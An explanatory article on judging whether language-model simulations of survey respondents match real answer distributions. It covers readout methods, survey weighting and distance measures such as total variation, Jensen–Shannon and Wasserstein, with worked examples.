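# Judging whether language model simulations of survey respondents match real response distributions

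## Simulated survey respondents and what a match can mean

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey question as a described person would. The researcher writes a short description of someone (the persona), adds the question and its answer options, and records which option the model picks. Repeating this for hundreds or thousands of personas produces a table of answers that looks like the result of an ordinary survey. Researchers call the whole set a silicon sample. Some use it to prepare a survey of real people and others use it to replace one, but both uses require checking whether the simulated answers match the answers real people give. "Match" has more than one meaning, because a simulation can reproduce a national result almost exactly and still be wrong about most of the people surveyed.

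### Where the practice came from

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced both the method and the name "silicon sampling". The researchers used GPT-3, released in 2020. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, they wrote a first-person backstory from that participant's own answers, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." They then had GPT-3 complete a sentence saying whom this person had voted for, and recorded the probability of each candidate's name. Averaged over all participants, the simulated Republican share was 39.1% in 2012, against 40.4% among the real participants. It was 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020, an election later than anything in GPT-3's training text.

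The backstories had a statistical purpose. People who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters, so a model trained on their text will not give a fair national average if simply asked for one. The simulated share of people giving answer $k$ is

$$\hat p(k)=\sum_b \pi(b)\,q(k\mid b),$$

where $\pi(b)$ is the share of people with backstory $b$ and $q(k\mid b)$ is the model's probability that such a person gives answer $k$. Taking the backstories from a nationally representative survey makes $\pi$ right. It does nothing for $q$, and $q$ is what an evaluation has to test. Argyle and colleagues called a model's success at this "algorithmic fidelity" and deliberately set no numerical threshold for how much of it is enough.

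*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes the procedure that has since become standard. The researcher calls the model once for each persona and question, treats the reply as one random draw from the answers such people would give, and pools the replies. In the paper's own run, 100 personas built from race, sex, age, education, income and party each answered 100 five-point questions from OpinionQA, a benchmark made from Pew Research Center polls.

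### What people want it for

The most modest use is the pilot test, in which a researcher tries out draft questions before paying for interviews. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, simulated 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area and registered their predictions for 22 new questions before the 2026 survey began. At this stage, a survey designer mostly wants to compare the candidate questions, to see which will draw nearly the same answer from everyone and which will separate one group from another. When the questions were ranked by average answer, the simulated and real rankings correlated at 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of the simulated averages were far off, however. For how often residents walk, the simulated average was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the real average was 0.67.

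*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a market research test by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that simulated responses to 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The simulation reproduced the ranking of products by purchase intent with about 90% of the reliability people reach when they take the same survey twice. Cummins (2025) notes in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* that Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics already sell synthetic respondents or panels.

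Political campaigns have also taken an interest in simulated respondents. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed researchers about focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters. Election forecasts are a stricter test because they can eventually be checked against the votes. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic data had a root mean squared error of 8.3 points on the two-party margin in 14 Senate races, compared with 6.4 for same-day polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in that result, but *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), written for Pew Research Center, reports similarly poor results on opinion questions.

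*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) says that one early hope for simulating survey respondents was to gain insight into groups that surveys seldom reach. But there are few real answers from these groups to check a simulation against.

### One question on a five-point scale

The 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked people how far they agreed that vaccines are safe, with options from strongly disagree to strongly agree. An ordered scale like this is often called a Likert scale, though strictly the term refers to a set of such questions whose answers the researcher combines. Analysts usually code the options 1 to 5, which preserves their order but also assumes they are equally spaced. Nobody has established that the step from "neither" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

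Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations…*, gave three models six facts about each of 340 people who had answered this question and asked the models to predict each person's answer. The table compares the real answers with the predictions of GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Huang and Lee report that 4% of people disagreed to some degree and 70% agreed. The split between the two disagree options, and between the two agree options, is approximate and was chosen to fit the average answer they report.

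| | 1 Strongly disagree | 2 Disagree | 3 Neither | 4 Agree | 5 Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real share (%) | 1 | 3 | 26 | 34 | 36 |
| Real cumulative share (%) | 1 | 4 | 30 | 64 | 100 |
| Simulated share (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 68 |
| Simulated cumulative share (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 100 |

The rows of plain shares are response distributions. The cumulative distribution gives, for each point on the scale, the share of answers at or below it. For example, 30% of the real people were neutral or lower, and none of the simulated ones were. Cumulative shares reflect the order of the categories. If a simulation got everything right except that it moved the 26% of neutral people to "agree", its cumulative shares would be wrong only at point 3. If it moved them to "strongly agree" instead, its cumulative shares would be wrong at points 3 and 4. The plain shares would show 26% of answers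 in the wrong category in both cases, so they wouldn't show that the second mistake is larger.

Real shares are estimates, and they need correcting before a model is compared with them, because some people are easier to interview than others. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2023) gives the example of young men, who are much harder to find at home than older women. Pollsters correct for this with survey weights. If older women make up 30 of every 100 respondents but only 20 of every 100 adults, each of their answers counts as two thirds of an answer, and answers from under-represented people count as more than one. The weighted share for an option is the sum of the weights of the people who chose it, divided by the sum of all the weights. A silicon sample needs the same care because its mix of personas serves as $\pi$ in the formula above, and personas copied from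 an unweighted sample reproduce that sample's imbalance.

Even after weighting, a survey has sampling error, the difference between the sample and the population that comes from interviewing these people and not others. For an option with true share $\theta$ and a simple random sample of $n$ people, its typical size is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. With 340 people and a share of 36%, that is about 2.6 percentage points. Pollsters usually quote a margin of sampling error, which AAPOR's *journalist guide to understanding polls surveys* links to a 95% confidence interval, a range that should include the true value 95 times out of 100. In this example, the margin is about 5 points either way. Interviewing four times as many people halves the error, but AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) notes that even samples of 10,000 have some.

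Adding personas makes a simulation's percentages steadier, but they settle on whatever the model gives for that question, which may be wrong. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares this error with the sampling error of a real survey. It defines a simulator as worth $r$ respondents if its squared error, averaged over many questions, equals that of $r$ people picked at random. Across 961 questions from older surveys, the best of sixteen models was worth 23 respondents, and on 250 polls taken after the models' training, the best was worth 49. On a question that splits 60 to 40, a random sample of 23 people would typically be off by about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 49 by about 7.

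### Four things that can match

All of this concerns one question and one population. A simulation can agree with real data on any of the following:

- the population's distribution on one question, meaning the share of all people who give each answer;
- each group's distribution, meaning the same shares among Republicans, say, or among women over sixty;
- each person's answer, where every simulated respondent has a real counterpart;
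- the joint distribution, meaning the share of people who give each combination of answers to several questions.

In an invented example, four people, two from a city and two from the surrounding county, each rate their satisfaction with life and then their happiness from 1 to 5. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) also pairs these two ratings to explain the problem.

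| | City, person A | City, person B | County, person C | County, person D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Simulated answers | 1, 5 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 5, 1 |

On each question, half the real people answer 5 and half answer 1, as do the simulated people, so the population distributions match exactly. But the simulation wrongly makes city residents the dissatisfied ones, and it shows no difference in happiness between city and county. It gets all four people wrong on satisfaction and two of them wrong on happiness. The real people who are satisfied are also happy, but the simulated answers to the two questions are unrelated.

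If a simulation gets every person's answer to every question right, all its distributions are right too. Correct group distributions, mixed in the correct proportions, add up to the correct population distribution, and a correct joint distribution gives the correct distribution for each question in it. These guarantees hold only for exact matches, and no simulation is exact. When matches are approximate, improving one kind can worsen another. For example, suppose 70% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and a model knows nothing else about them. If it answers yes for everyone, it is right for 70% of them, but its distribution is 100 to 0. If it answers yes at random 70% of the time, its distribution is right, but it agrees with only 58% of them ($0.7^2+0.3^2$).

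The same thing happens with real models. On a second question, about confidence in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety, Huang and Lee found that more formal prompts brought the answers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 closer to individuals' answers but moved its overall distribution further from the real one. Cummins tried 252 ways of setting up one simulation of 85 people and scored each on how well it ranked the people, reproduced the response distributions and recovered the correlation between two scales. Set-ups that did well on one of these often did poorly on another. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, deliberately built an extreme case, a generator that draws each answer separately from the real distribution for that question. Its output is indistinguishable from human data on each question, but the combinations of answers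 its simulated respondents give are far from those of real respondents.

The original voting study, by Argyle and colleagues, had a milder version of the problem. Simulated and reported votes agreed for 85% to 89% of participants, but for only 53% to 62% of independents who leaned to neither party, which is not much better than chance.

### Which match a use depends on

Someone who wants a single national percentage needs only the population's distribution. Even then, a small error can matter if the purpose is to pick a winner. *RADIUS* (Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) describes a question on which 53% of people preferred one statement and 46% the other, while the simulation had 45% and 54%, so most of the distribution was right but the majority preference was reversed.

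A researcher studying a small group needs a match to that group's own distribution, and an accurate national figure is almost no evidence of one. If the group is 5% of the population, an error of 40 percentage points within it moves the national figure by only 2 points. A company setting a price needs to know how each person's answers are linked. In an example from Huang, Li and Shao, the estimate of demand depends on how often a person buys and what the same person pays. Predicting what a particular customer or panel member would say requires a person-by-person match. Łajewska and colleagues note that this is rarely possible to check, because few data sets pair each simulated respondent with a real one.

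Pilot tests require less than any of these, since the simulation only has to rank the questions correctly. But a designer who wants to drop questions that everybody answers alike has to rank them by the spread of their answers, and Bafna and colleagues' unmodified model fell short on that ranking, with a correlation of 0.31. Before computing any score, an evaluator therefore needs to decide which of the four matches the intended use depends on and which measure would expose a failure of that match.

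## Getting comparable answer distributions from a model and a survey

To compare a simulation with a survey, an evaluator needs each answer option's share of responses in both. To produce text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment). A readout is a way of turning the text or the probabilities into shares for options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The same model can score well under one readout and worse than guessing under another.

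### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took the probabilities directly. They built the OpinionQA benchmark, labelled the answer options A, B, C and so on, and looked up the log probability $\ell_k$ that the model's next token would be the letter of option $k$. The share for that option is

$$q(k)=\frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}},$$

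where the sum runs over the answer options and ignores every other token. This takes one call per question and involves no random draws, but the researcher needs access to the probabilities, and many services give only part of them. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, note that OpenAI's interface returns the 20 most likely tokens, so an unpopular option may get no probability at all. The first token may also not be an answer. If a model is about to write "My answer is C", most of its probability sits on "My", and the small amounts left on the letters are a poor guide to what follows. Ahnert and colleagues tried blocking all tokens except the options, and also tried supplying the words "My answer is" themselves and reading the probabilities after them.

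Neither fix addresses the main failure, which is that the probabilities concentrate on one or two options. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed this by telling a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asking it to simulate a flip. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the token for heads should have a probability of 0.7. The token probabilities were far from the right values even though the prompt contained them. The model came much closer when it wrote out a run of 30 flips or stated the chances directly.

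An evaluator can flatten the probabilities by replacing $q(k)$ with a value proportional to $q(k)^{1/T}$, where the temperature $T$ is above 1. This doesn't change which option is most likely. But choosing $T$ well requires some real answers to fit it to.

Repeated sampling, in which the evaluator asks the same question many times and counts the replies, works with any model because it doesn't require access to token probabilities. However, when the reply is a single letter, the shares converge on those probabilities, so they are concentrated on a few answers in the same way and also have sampling error. With 100 calls, a share of 40% is typically off by about 5 points. Asking the same persona again also mostly produces the same answer. In a test described in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models each answered a questionnaire 20 times for each of 30 simulated people. The repeats had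 a median consistency of 0.87, on a scale where 1 means that all the variation lies between people, compared with a published figure of 0.78 for real people who retake such a questionnaire.

The problem is worse when there are many options. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), when Llama-3.3-70B named one flight destination at a time, its choices were concentrated on very few airports. When asked for a whole distribution in a single request, it included 34 or 35 destinations. Measuring the rare destinations by repeated sampling would take thousands of calls.

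### One answer per persona

Most silicon samples vary the persona instead of repeating the same prompt, and count one answer from each persona. This takes one call per persona and question, or fewer if several questions go into one call. It also gives each simulated respondent a definite answer, which an evaluator needs to check individual respondents. Many services can restrict the output to valid options, so that every reply is readable.

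The weakness is that the spread may come only from differences between personas. As in the yes-or-no example in the previous section, a model that always returns the most likely answer for a persona leaves out people who fit that persona but would answer differently, and adding personas doesn't help. In the vaccine example, the simulated answers likewise fall on only two of the five scale points.

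How well a model captures the differences between people depends partly on its training. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models on distributions built from individual predictions. General-purpose models were better at predicting the average but understated how much people differ. Models trained on behavioural data preserved more of that variety.

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes one alternative, which is to have the model give a full set of percentages for each persona and then average them. Another is to ask the model directly for the population's percentages, without personas. Bang and colleagues found that a panel of sixteen personas did not consistently beat this direct request, even though the panel takes many more model calls.

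### Distributions stated in text

A stated distribution is a reply such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". One call covers a whole population or group, and any text interface works. However, the model must be able to produce sensible percentages. The three smallest open models that Bang and colleagues tested could not, so the researchers rescaled those models' token probabilities and used them instead. A stated distribution also contains no individual respondents, so it can't show whether the simulation predicts particular people's answers correctly or how their answers to different questions are related.

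Meister and colleagues' 2024 benchmark is the starting point for most later work on readouts. They tested five models on three sets of questions:

- 100 contested questions from OpinionQA, with real answers from six US groups;
- 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection drawn from cross-national surveys, chosen because countries disagree about them;
- a new set in which 346 people rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they were to read each of 26 books from a list of 235.

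The researchers prompted the model to answer as a particular group, such as Democrats, and in some runs also gave it that group's real answers to five similar questions. They compared three ways of getting the model's answer distribution: reading its token probabilities, having it write 30 answers in one reply, and asking it to state the distribution. The table gives the average total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change category for the model's distribution to match the group's.

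| Model | Stated distribution | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, adjusted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

Giving every option an equal share, which requires no knowledge of the group, scores 0.363. The unadjusted token probabilities did worse than this baseline, while the same models' stated distributions did clearly better.

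Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap, and measure it as the percentage by which the error grows when the model has to produce answers instead of describing their distribution. It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Opus. The gap overstates how much worse the models are at sampling, because even thirty answers drawn from the true distribution would have an error of about 0.115 due to the small sample, while a stated distribution has no sampling error.

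The stated distributions were also less impressive than the table suggests. Crowd workers who guessed the percentages for the US opinion and book questions scored 0.250, while GPT-4 scored 0.204. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would run a social survey by asking people to guess what others think.

### What later comparisons found

Ahnert and colleagues simulated individuals rather than groups. They covered every respondent in three election surveys (the US in 2016, Germany in 2017 and 2025) and a sample of 500 people who had answered seven five-point questions from Pew Research Center. They used ten open-weight models and eight ways of getting answers from them, which produced 32 million simulated answers. Requiring the model to choose one of the valid options was the most dependable way to predict what each person said. The best general way to estimate the share of a group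 giving each answer was to have the model state percentages for each person and average them. Token probabilities often did badly, especially in the German surveys, which had nine or ten options, and they were unstable when the researchers relabelled or reversed the options. Having the model write out its reasoning first brought no consistent benefit and took far more computing.

On the five-point questions, however, which were the only ordered scales in the comparison, the readouts hardly differed, and stated percentages did slightly worse than a single restricted choice. Seven questions are too few to settle this, but the advantage of stated percentages is less certain for Likert scales than the overall result suggests.

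Stated distributions are also biased. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured how evenly answers spread over the options, from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (all options are equally popular). Across Meister and colleagues' three data sets, real answers averaged 0.75. Token probabilities from six models averaged 0.32, which is much too sharp, and stated distributions averaged 0.85, which is somewhat too flat.

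A model that states nearly even distributions can score well by accident. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey by how closely their answers matched the distributions stated by OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, without telling it to answer as any nationality. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents had spread their answers almost evenly over the options, as the model tends to do anyway.

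They also found that when three models answered as particular groups, the most common answer in the stated distribution differed from the answer with the highest token probability on 37% of World Values Survey questions. A model can therefore score well for stating a distribution whose most common answer it wouldn't give if it had to choose one.

To reconcile the two, Liu and colleagues mixed them:

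$$D=w\,D_{\text{token}}+(1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}.$$

They fitted the weight $w$ to keep the mixture close to the stated distribution, with a penalty whenever the mixture's top answer differed from the answer with the highest token probability. Agreement on the top answer rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the total variation distance from real answers also rose, from 28.8% to 33.8%. This makes the mixture a poor choice for someone who only wants the population's shares, though it makes more sense for someone who plans to use the same model to generate single answers and wants the evaluation to reflect how it will behave.

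### Free text mapped to the scale

Another approach lets the model answer in its own words instead of with a number or a letter. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which was used on the 57 personal-care surveys mentioned earlier. The researchers gave the model a consumer's demographic details and a product concept, asked how likely it was to buy the product, and let it reply in a sentence or two. They then used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, to compare the reply with five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale. The lowest was something like "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it".

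If $\gamma_r$ is the similarity between the reply and the anchor for point $r$, the basic form of the method gives that point the probability

$$p(r)=\frac{\gamma_r-\gamma_{\min}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}(\gamma_s-\gamma_{\min})},$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the lowest of the five similarities. Suppose the similarities are 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.70. After subtracting 0.60 from each, the probabilities come out at 0%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 33%. Without the subtraction, they would all lie between 18% and 22%, because sentences about buying a product resemble each other whatever their verdict. The width of the final distribution therefore depends partly on this formula and on the wording of the anchors. Maier and colleagues averaged the result over six sets of anchors.

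They scored each survey by Kolmogorov–Smirnov similarity, which is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. When the models gave a number directly, GPT-4o scored 0.26 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.39. The models mostly answered 3, while consumers mostly answered 4 or 5. Semantic similarity rating raised the scores to 0.88 and 0.80. When each model instead converted its own free text into a single number, the scores were 0.72 and 0.59, so some of the improvement came from letting the model write freely and some from spreading each reply over several scale points.

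The researchers adjusted the anchors by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the scores don't show how well the method works on a new questionnaire, which would need its own anchors. When they left out all the demographic details in another run, Gemini's similarity score rose to 0.91, but its ability to rank the products fell from 92% to 50% of what the noise in the human data allows. The real average was close to 4.0 for every product, so a simulation that gives every product similarly high ratings will match the distributions well but be of little use for choosing a product. All nine researchers worked for PyMC Labs or Colgate-Palmolive, the companies behind the test.

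### Decision models and how a vector becomes an answer

Since September 2026, several companies have offered decision models, which return a probability for each answer option and no text. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) used fourteen of them to simulate 100 employees. A request contains a profile of the person and a list of questions, each with its ordered options, and most of these services accept at least 64 questions per request. Refusals and unreadable replies can't occur. Running 68 questions for 100 people on all fourteen models cost $1.27. But the services are new and documented only on the providers' own pages, and the probabilities can still be wrong about the people being simulated.

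For one employee's response to the statement "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time", a model called Jev 1.13 gave probabilities of 1%, 15%, 53%, 30% and 1% for the five options from "never" to "always", scored 1 to 5. An analyst who needs a single answer can round the mean (3.15, so 3), take the most likely category (also 3), or draw a category at random with these probabilities. The table adds an invented second person and shows the results for a population split equally between people like these two.

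| Share giving each answer (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector for the first person | 1 | 15 | 53 | 30 | 1 |
| Vector for the second person (mean 3.70) | 0 | 5 | 35 | 45 | 15 |
| Population, random draws (expected) | 0.5 | 10 | 44 | 37.5 | 8 |
| Population, rounded means | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Rounding removes every 1, 2 and 5. The total variance of the answers $Y$ has two parts,

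$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid b)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid b]\big),$$

where $b$ is the person's profile. The first part is the uncertainty about each person's answer, and the second is the difference between people's means. Random draws keep both. A mean keeps only the second, which is usually small, and rounding it then leaves a few whole numbers near the middle. Taking the most likely category also throws away the uncertainty about each person. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's data, the typical spread of the rounded answers was between 24% and 59% of the human spread, depending on the model.

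To compare distributions on one question, an analyst can average the vectors without converting them to single answers. Random draws give the same shares on average, but drawing each question separately weakens the correlations between a person's answers. No conversion is best for every purpose, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend choosing one before computing any scores. Otherwise, an analyst can try all three and report only the one with the best score.

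### Preparing the survey side

Before the real answers can serve as a reference, the analyst also needs to apply the survey weights described earlier. For a group such as Democrats, this means rescaling the weights to add up to 1 within the group. If each persona copies a real respondent, the simulated answer should carry that respondent's weight too. It also makes sense to use as many real answers as possible. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), for example, estimates the human distributions from the full survey files but simulates only about 100 people per question.

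Refusals don't belong on an agreement scale. Santurkar and colleagues removed them from both the human and model answers, rescaled the remaining shares to add up to 100%, and compared the refusal rates separately. Analysts also have to decide how to treat "don't know". Suppose 50% of people agree, 30% disagree and 20% don't know. If the analyst excludes the "don't know" answers, 62.5% of the remaining people agree. If the analyst codes them as the midpoint instead, agreement stays at 50% and 20% of people count as neutral. When a model wasn't offered "don't know" as an option, its answers should be compared with the first version, because it couldn't have given the "don't know" answers included in the second.

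A model's invalid replies are also a form of non-response. Dropping them can make a simulation look more accurate than it is, particularly if the model fails mostly on certain groups or sensitive questions. Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid replies as wrong when scoring individuals, and excluded any run with more than 10% invalid replies when scoring groups.

The middle of the scale is harder to handle. Some questions list a noncommittal option last, for example "increased", "decreased", "about the same". Coding these as 1, 2 and 3 would put "about the same" furthest from "increased". Santurkar and colleagues gave such an option the average of the other codes, here 1.5. Even when "neither agree nor disagree" is already at the midpoint, its meaning is unclear, because some people choose it to express a balanced view and others because they have no view. Evaluators usually can't tell these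 groups apart from the survey file. Models often choose the midpoint too readily, so an evaluator should report the share of midpoint answers for both the model and the survey, as well as the overall distance between the distributions.

Reverse-worded items cause a more mechanical error. Questionnaires often mix statements such as "I usually resist new ideas" with positive ones, and the data file may store the answers already reversed, so that a high number always means a positive attitude. On a scale from 1 to 5, the reversed answer is $6-x$. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found they had reversed the human answers but not the models' in the first version of *Plausible but Not Valid*. On the statement about new ideas, the human average was 4.14 after reversal, and GPT-5.4-mini's was 1.97 before it. Reversing the model's answers raises its average to 4.03 and reduces the gap from 2.17 points to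 0.11. After they corrected all thirteen reversed items, GPT-5.4-mini dropped from first place to tenth and MiniMax M3 took the lead. They suggest checking one item whose answer is obvious, which is enough to catch the mistake.

Finally, the model should be given the options in the order that respondents saw them. Many evaluators shuffle the options and average the results to cancel out a model's bias toward certain positions. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) points out that if the survey used one fixed order, shuffling changes what the simulation estimates. People's answers can also depend on the order, and the survey recorded them under only one. If the survey showed half its respondents the scale from "strongly agree" downwards and the other half the reverse, half the simulated respondents should get each version.

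## Distances between two answer distributions

Once the real and simulated shares cover the same options, an evaluator can summarize their difference in one number. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, describe ten ways of doing this and warn that the choice needs care. The five measures common in work on simulated respondents are total variation, Kullback–Leibler divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the Wasserstein distance. An invented example shows how much their results can differ. H is the human distribution on a five-point agreement scale, and A, B and C are three simulations.

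| Share giving each answer (%) | 1 Strongly disagree | 2 Disagree | 3 Neither | 4 Agree | 5 Strongly agree | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (human) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 3.15 |
| A | 10 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 15 | 3.35 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 30 | 25 | 35 | 3.75 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 50 | 25 | 5 | 3.15 |

Simulation A moves 20% of people one step, from "neither" to "agree". Simulation B moves 20% of people three steps, from "disagree" to "strongly agree". Simulation C moves 10% of people from each end of the scale to the middle. Its mean equals the human mean, but its standard deviation is 0.79, compared with 1.19 for the human responses. This narrow spread is typical of silicon samples.

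### Measures that ignore the order of the options

Write $p_k$ for the human share of option $k$ and $q_k$ for the simulated share. Total variation distance is

$$TV=\tfrac12\sum_k |p_k-q_k|.$$

For A, the shares differ by 20 points at "neither" and 20 points at "agree". Half the sum is 20 points, or 0.20. The distance is also 0.20 for B and C. We halve the sum because it counts every misplaced answer twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. Gibbs and Su note that some authors don't halve the sum, which doubles every value.

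As in the comparison of readouts, this measure is the share of answers that would have to change category. It doesn't depend on how far they would have to move, so it can't distinguish A from B.

Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the ratio between the two shares:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is measured in bits. It is the average number of extra bits needed to record the human answers with a code designed for the simulated ones. It is 0.26 bits for A and infinite for B and C, because each has a zero share for an option that some real people chose.

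With small samples, even a perfect simulation can receive an infinite penalty by chance. If 2% of people choose an option, a perfect simulation of 100 respondents will miss it about 13% of the time. Analysts often replace zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on that number. In B, the "disagree" option contributes 1.53 bits if the analyst replaces its zero with 0.1%, and 0.86 bits if the analyst uses 1%.

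Kullback–Leibler divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. With the simulation first, $KL(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.22 bits for A, 0.43 for B and 0.29 for C, all finite. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* also puts the model first, and uses Kullback–Leibler because most of its census questions have no natural order. This direction adds little penalty when a model leaves out answers that real people give, as simulated respondents often do.

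Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$JSD=\tfrac12 KL(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 KL(q\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and always lies between 0 and 1 bit. It is 0.059 for A, 0.130 for B and 0.087 for C. Some researchers instead report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, as *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) does for questions without ordered options. The distance for A is 0.24, so published values of 0.059 and 0.24 can describe the same fit. With natural logarithms, the divergence for A is 0.041.

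Jensen–Shannon divergence ranks A first and B last, which seems sensible, but it ignores the order of the scale. If "disagree" and "strongly agree" were neighbouring options, B's error would be as mild as A's, but B's divergence would still be 0.130.

### Measures that use the order

The other two measures start from cumulative shares. Let $F_k$ be the human share at or below point $k$, and $G_k$ the simulated share. The table gives $F_k-G_k$ in percentage points. It omits point 5 because both cumulative shares are always 100% there.

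| Human minus simulated cumulative share | At 1 | At or below 2 | At or below 3 | At or below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest of these gaps, ignoring the sign. It is 0.20 for A and B and 0.10 for C. Each gap is the error in a percentage that a pollster might publish, such as the share who agree or strongly agree, which is 40% among the humans, 60% in A and B, and 30% in C. The statistic is therefore the largest error that can result from splitting the scale at a single point. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (Hong, Caldas and Liu, 2025) uses it to test whether GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers could come from the same distribution as people's.

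This statistic doesn't depend on how many points on the scale have a large gap, so A and B tie. C scores best of the three, even though it has lost all of the strong disagreement and two thirds of the strong agreement. This matters for the purchase-intent test described earlier, which scored simulations by 1 minus this statistic.

The Wasserstein distance adds up all the gaps:

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|F_k-G_k|,$$

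where $K$ is the number of options. The results are 0.20 steps for A, 0.60 for B and 0.40 for C. If an analyst pairs each real respondent with a simulated one, as closely as possible overall, the distance is the average number of steps between the two. The 20% of people whom B moved three steps contribute 0.60.

The Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the difference between the two means, and it equals that difference when all the movement is in one direction, as in A and B. C has no difference in means, so its distance of 0.40 comes entirely from the wrong spread. Reporting the difference in means alongside the distance helps a reader tell a shifted distribution from a squeezed one.

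| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Kullback–Leibler, human first (bits) | 0.26 | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.087 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein (scale steps) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

### OpinionQA's alignment score

Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA because it reflects how far apart answers are on an ordered scale. Suppose everyone in a population answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that runs down to "not at all". One model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". The Wasserstein distance is one step for the first model and three for the second. Total variation is 1 for both models, Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for both, and Jensen–Shannon and Kolmogorov–Smirnov are also the same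 for both. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the Wasserstein distance for ten-point questions, where an error can be as large as nine steps.

Santurkar and colleagues turned the distance into an alignment score, averaged over a set of questions $Q$:

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W_q}{N_q-1}\right),$$

where $N_q$ is the number of options, leaving out refusals. On a five-point scale the greatest possible distance is four steps, so A scores 0.95, B scores 0.85 and C scores 0.90.

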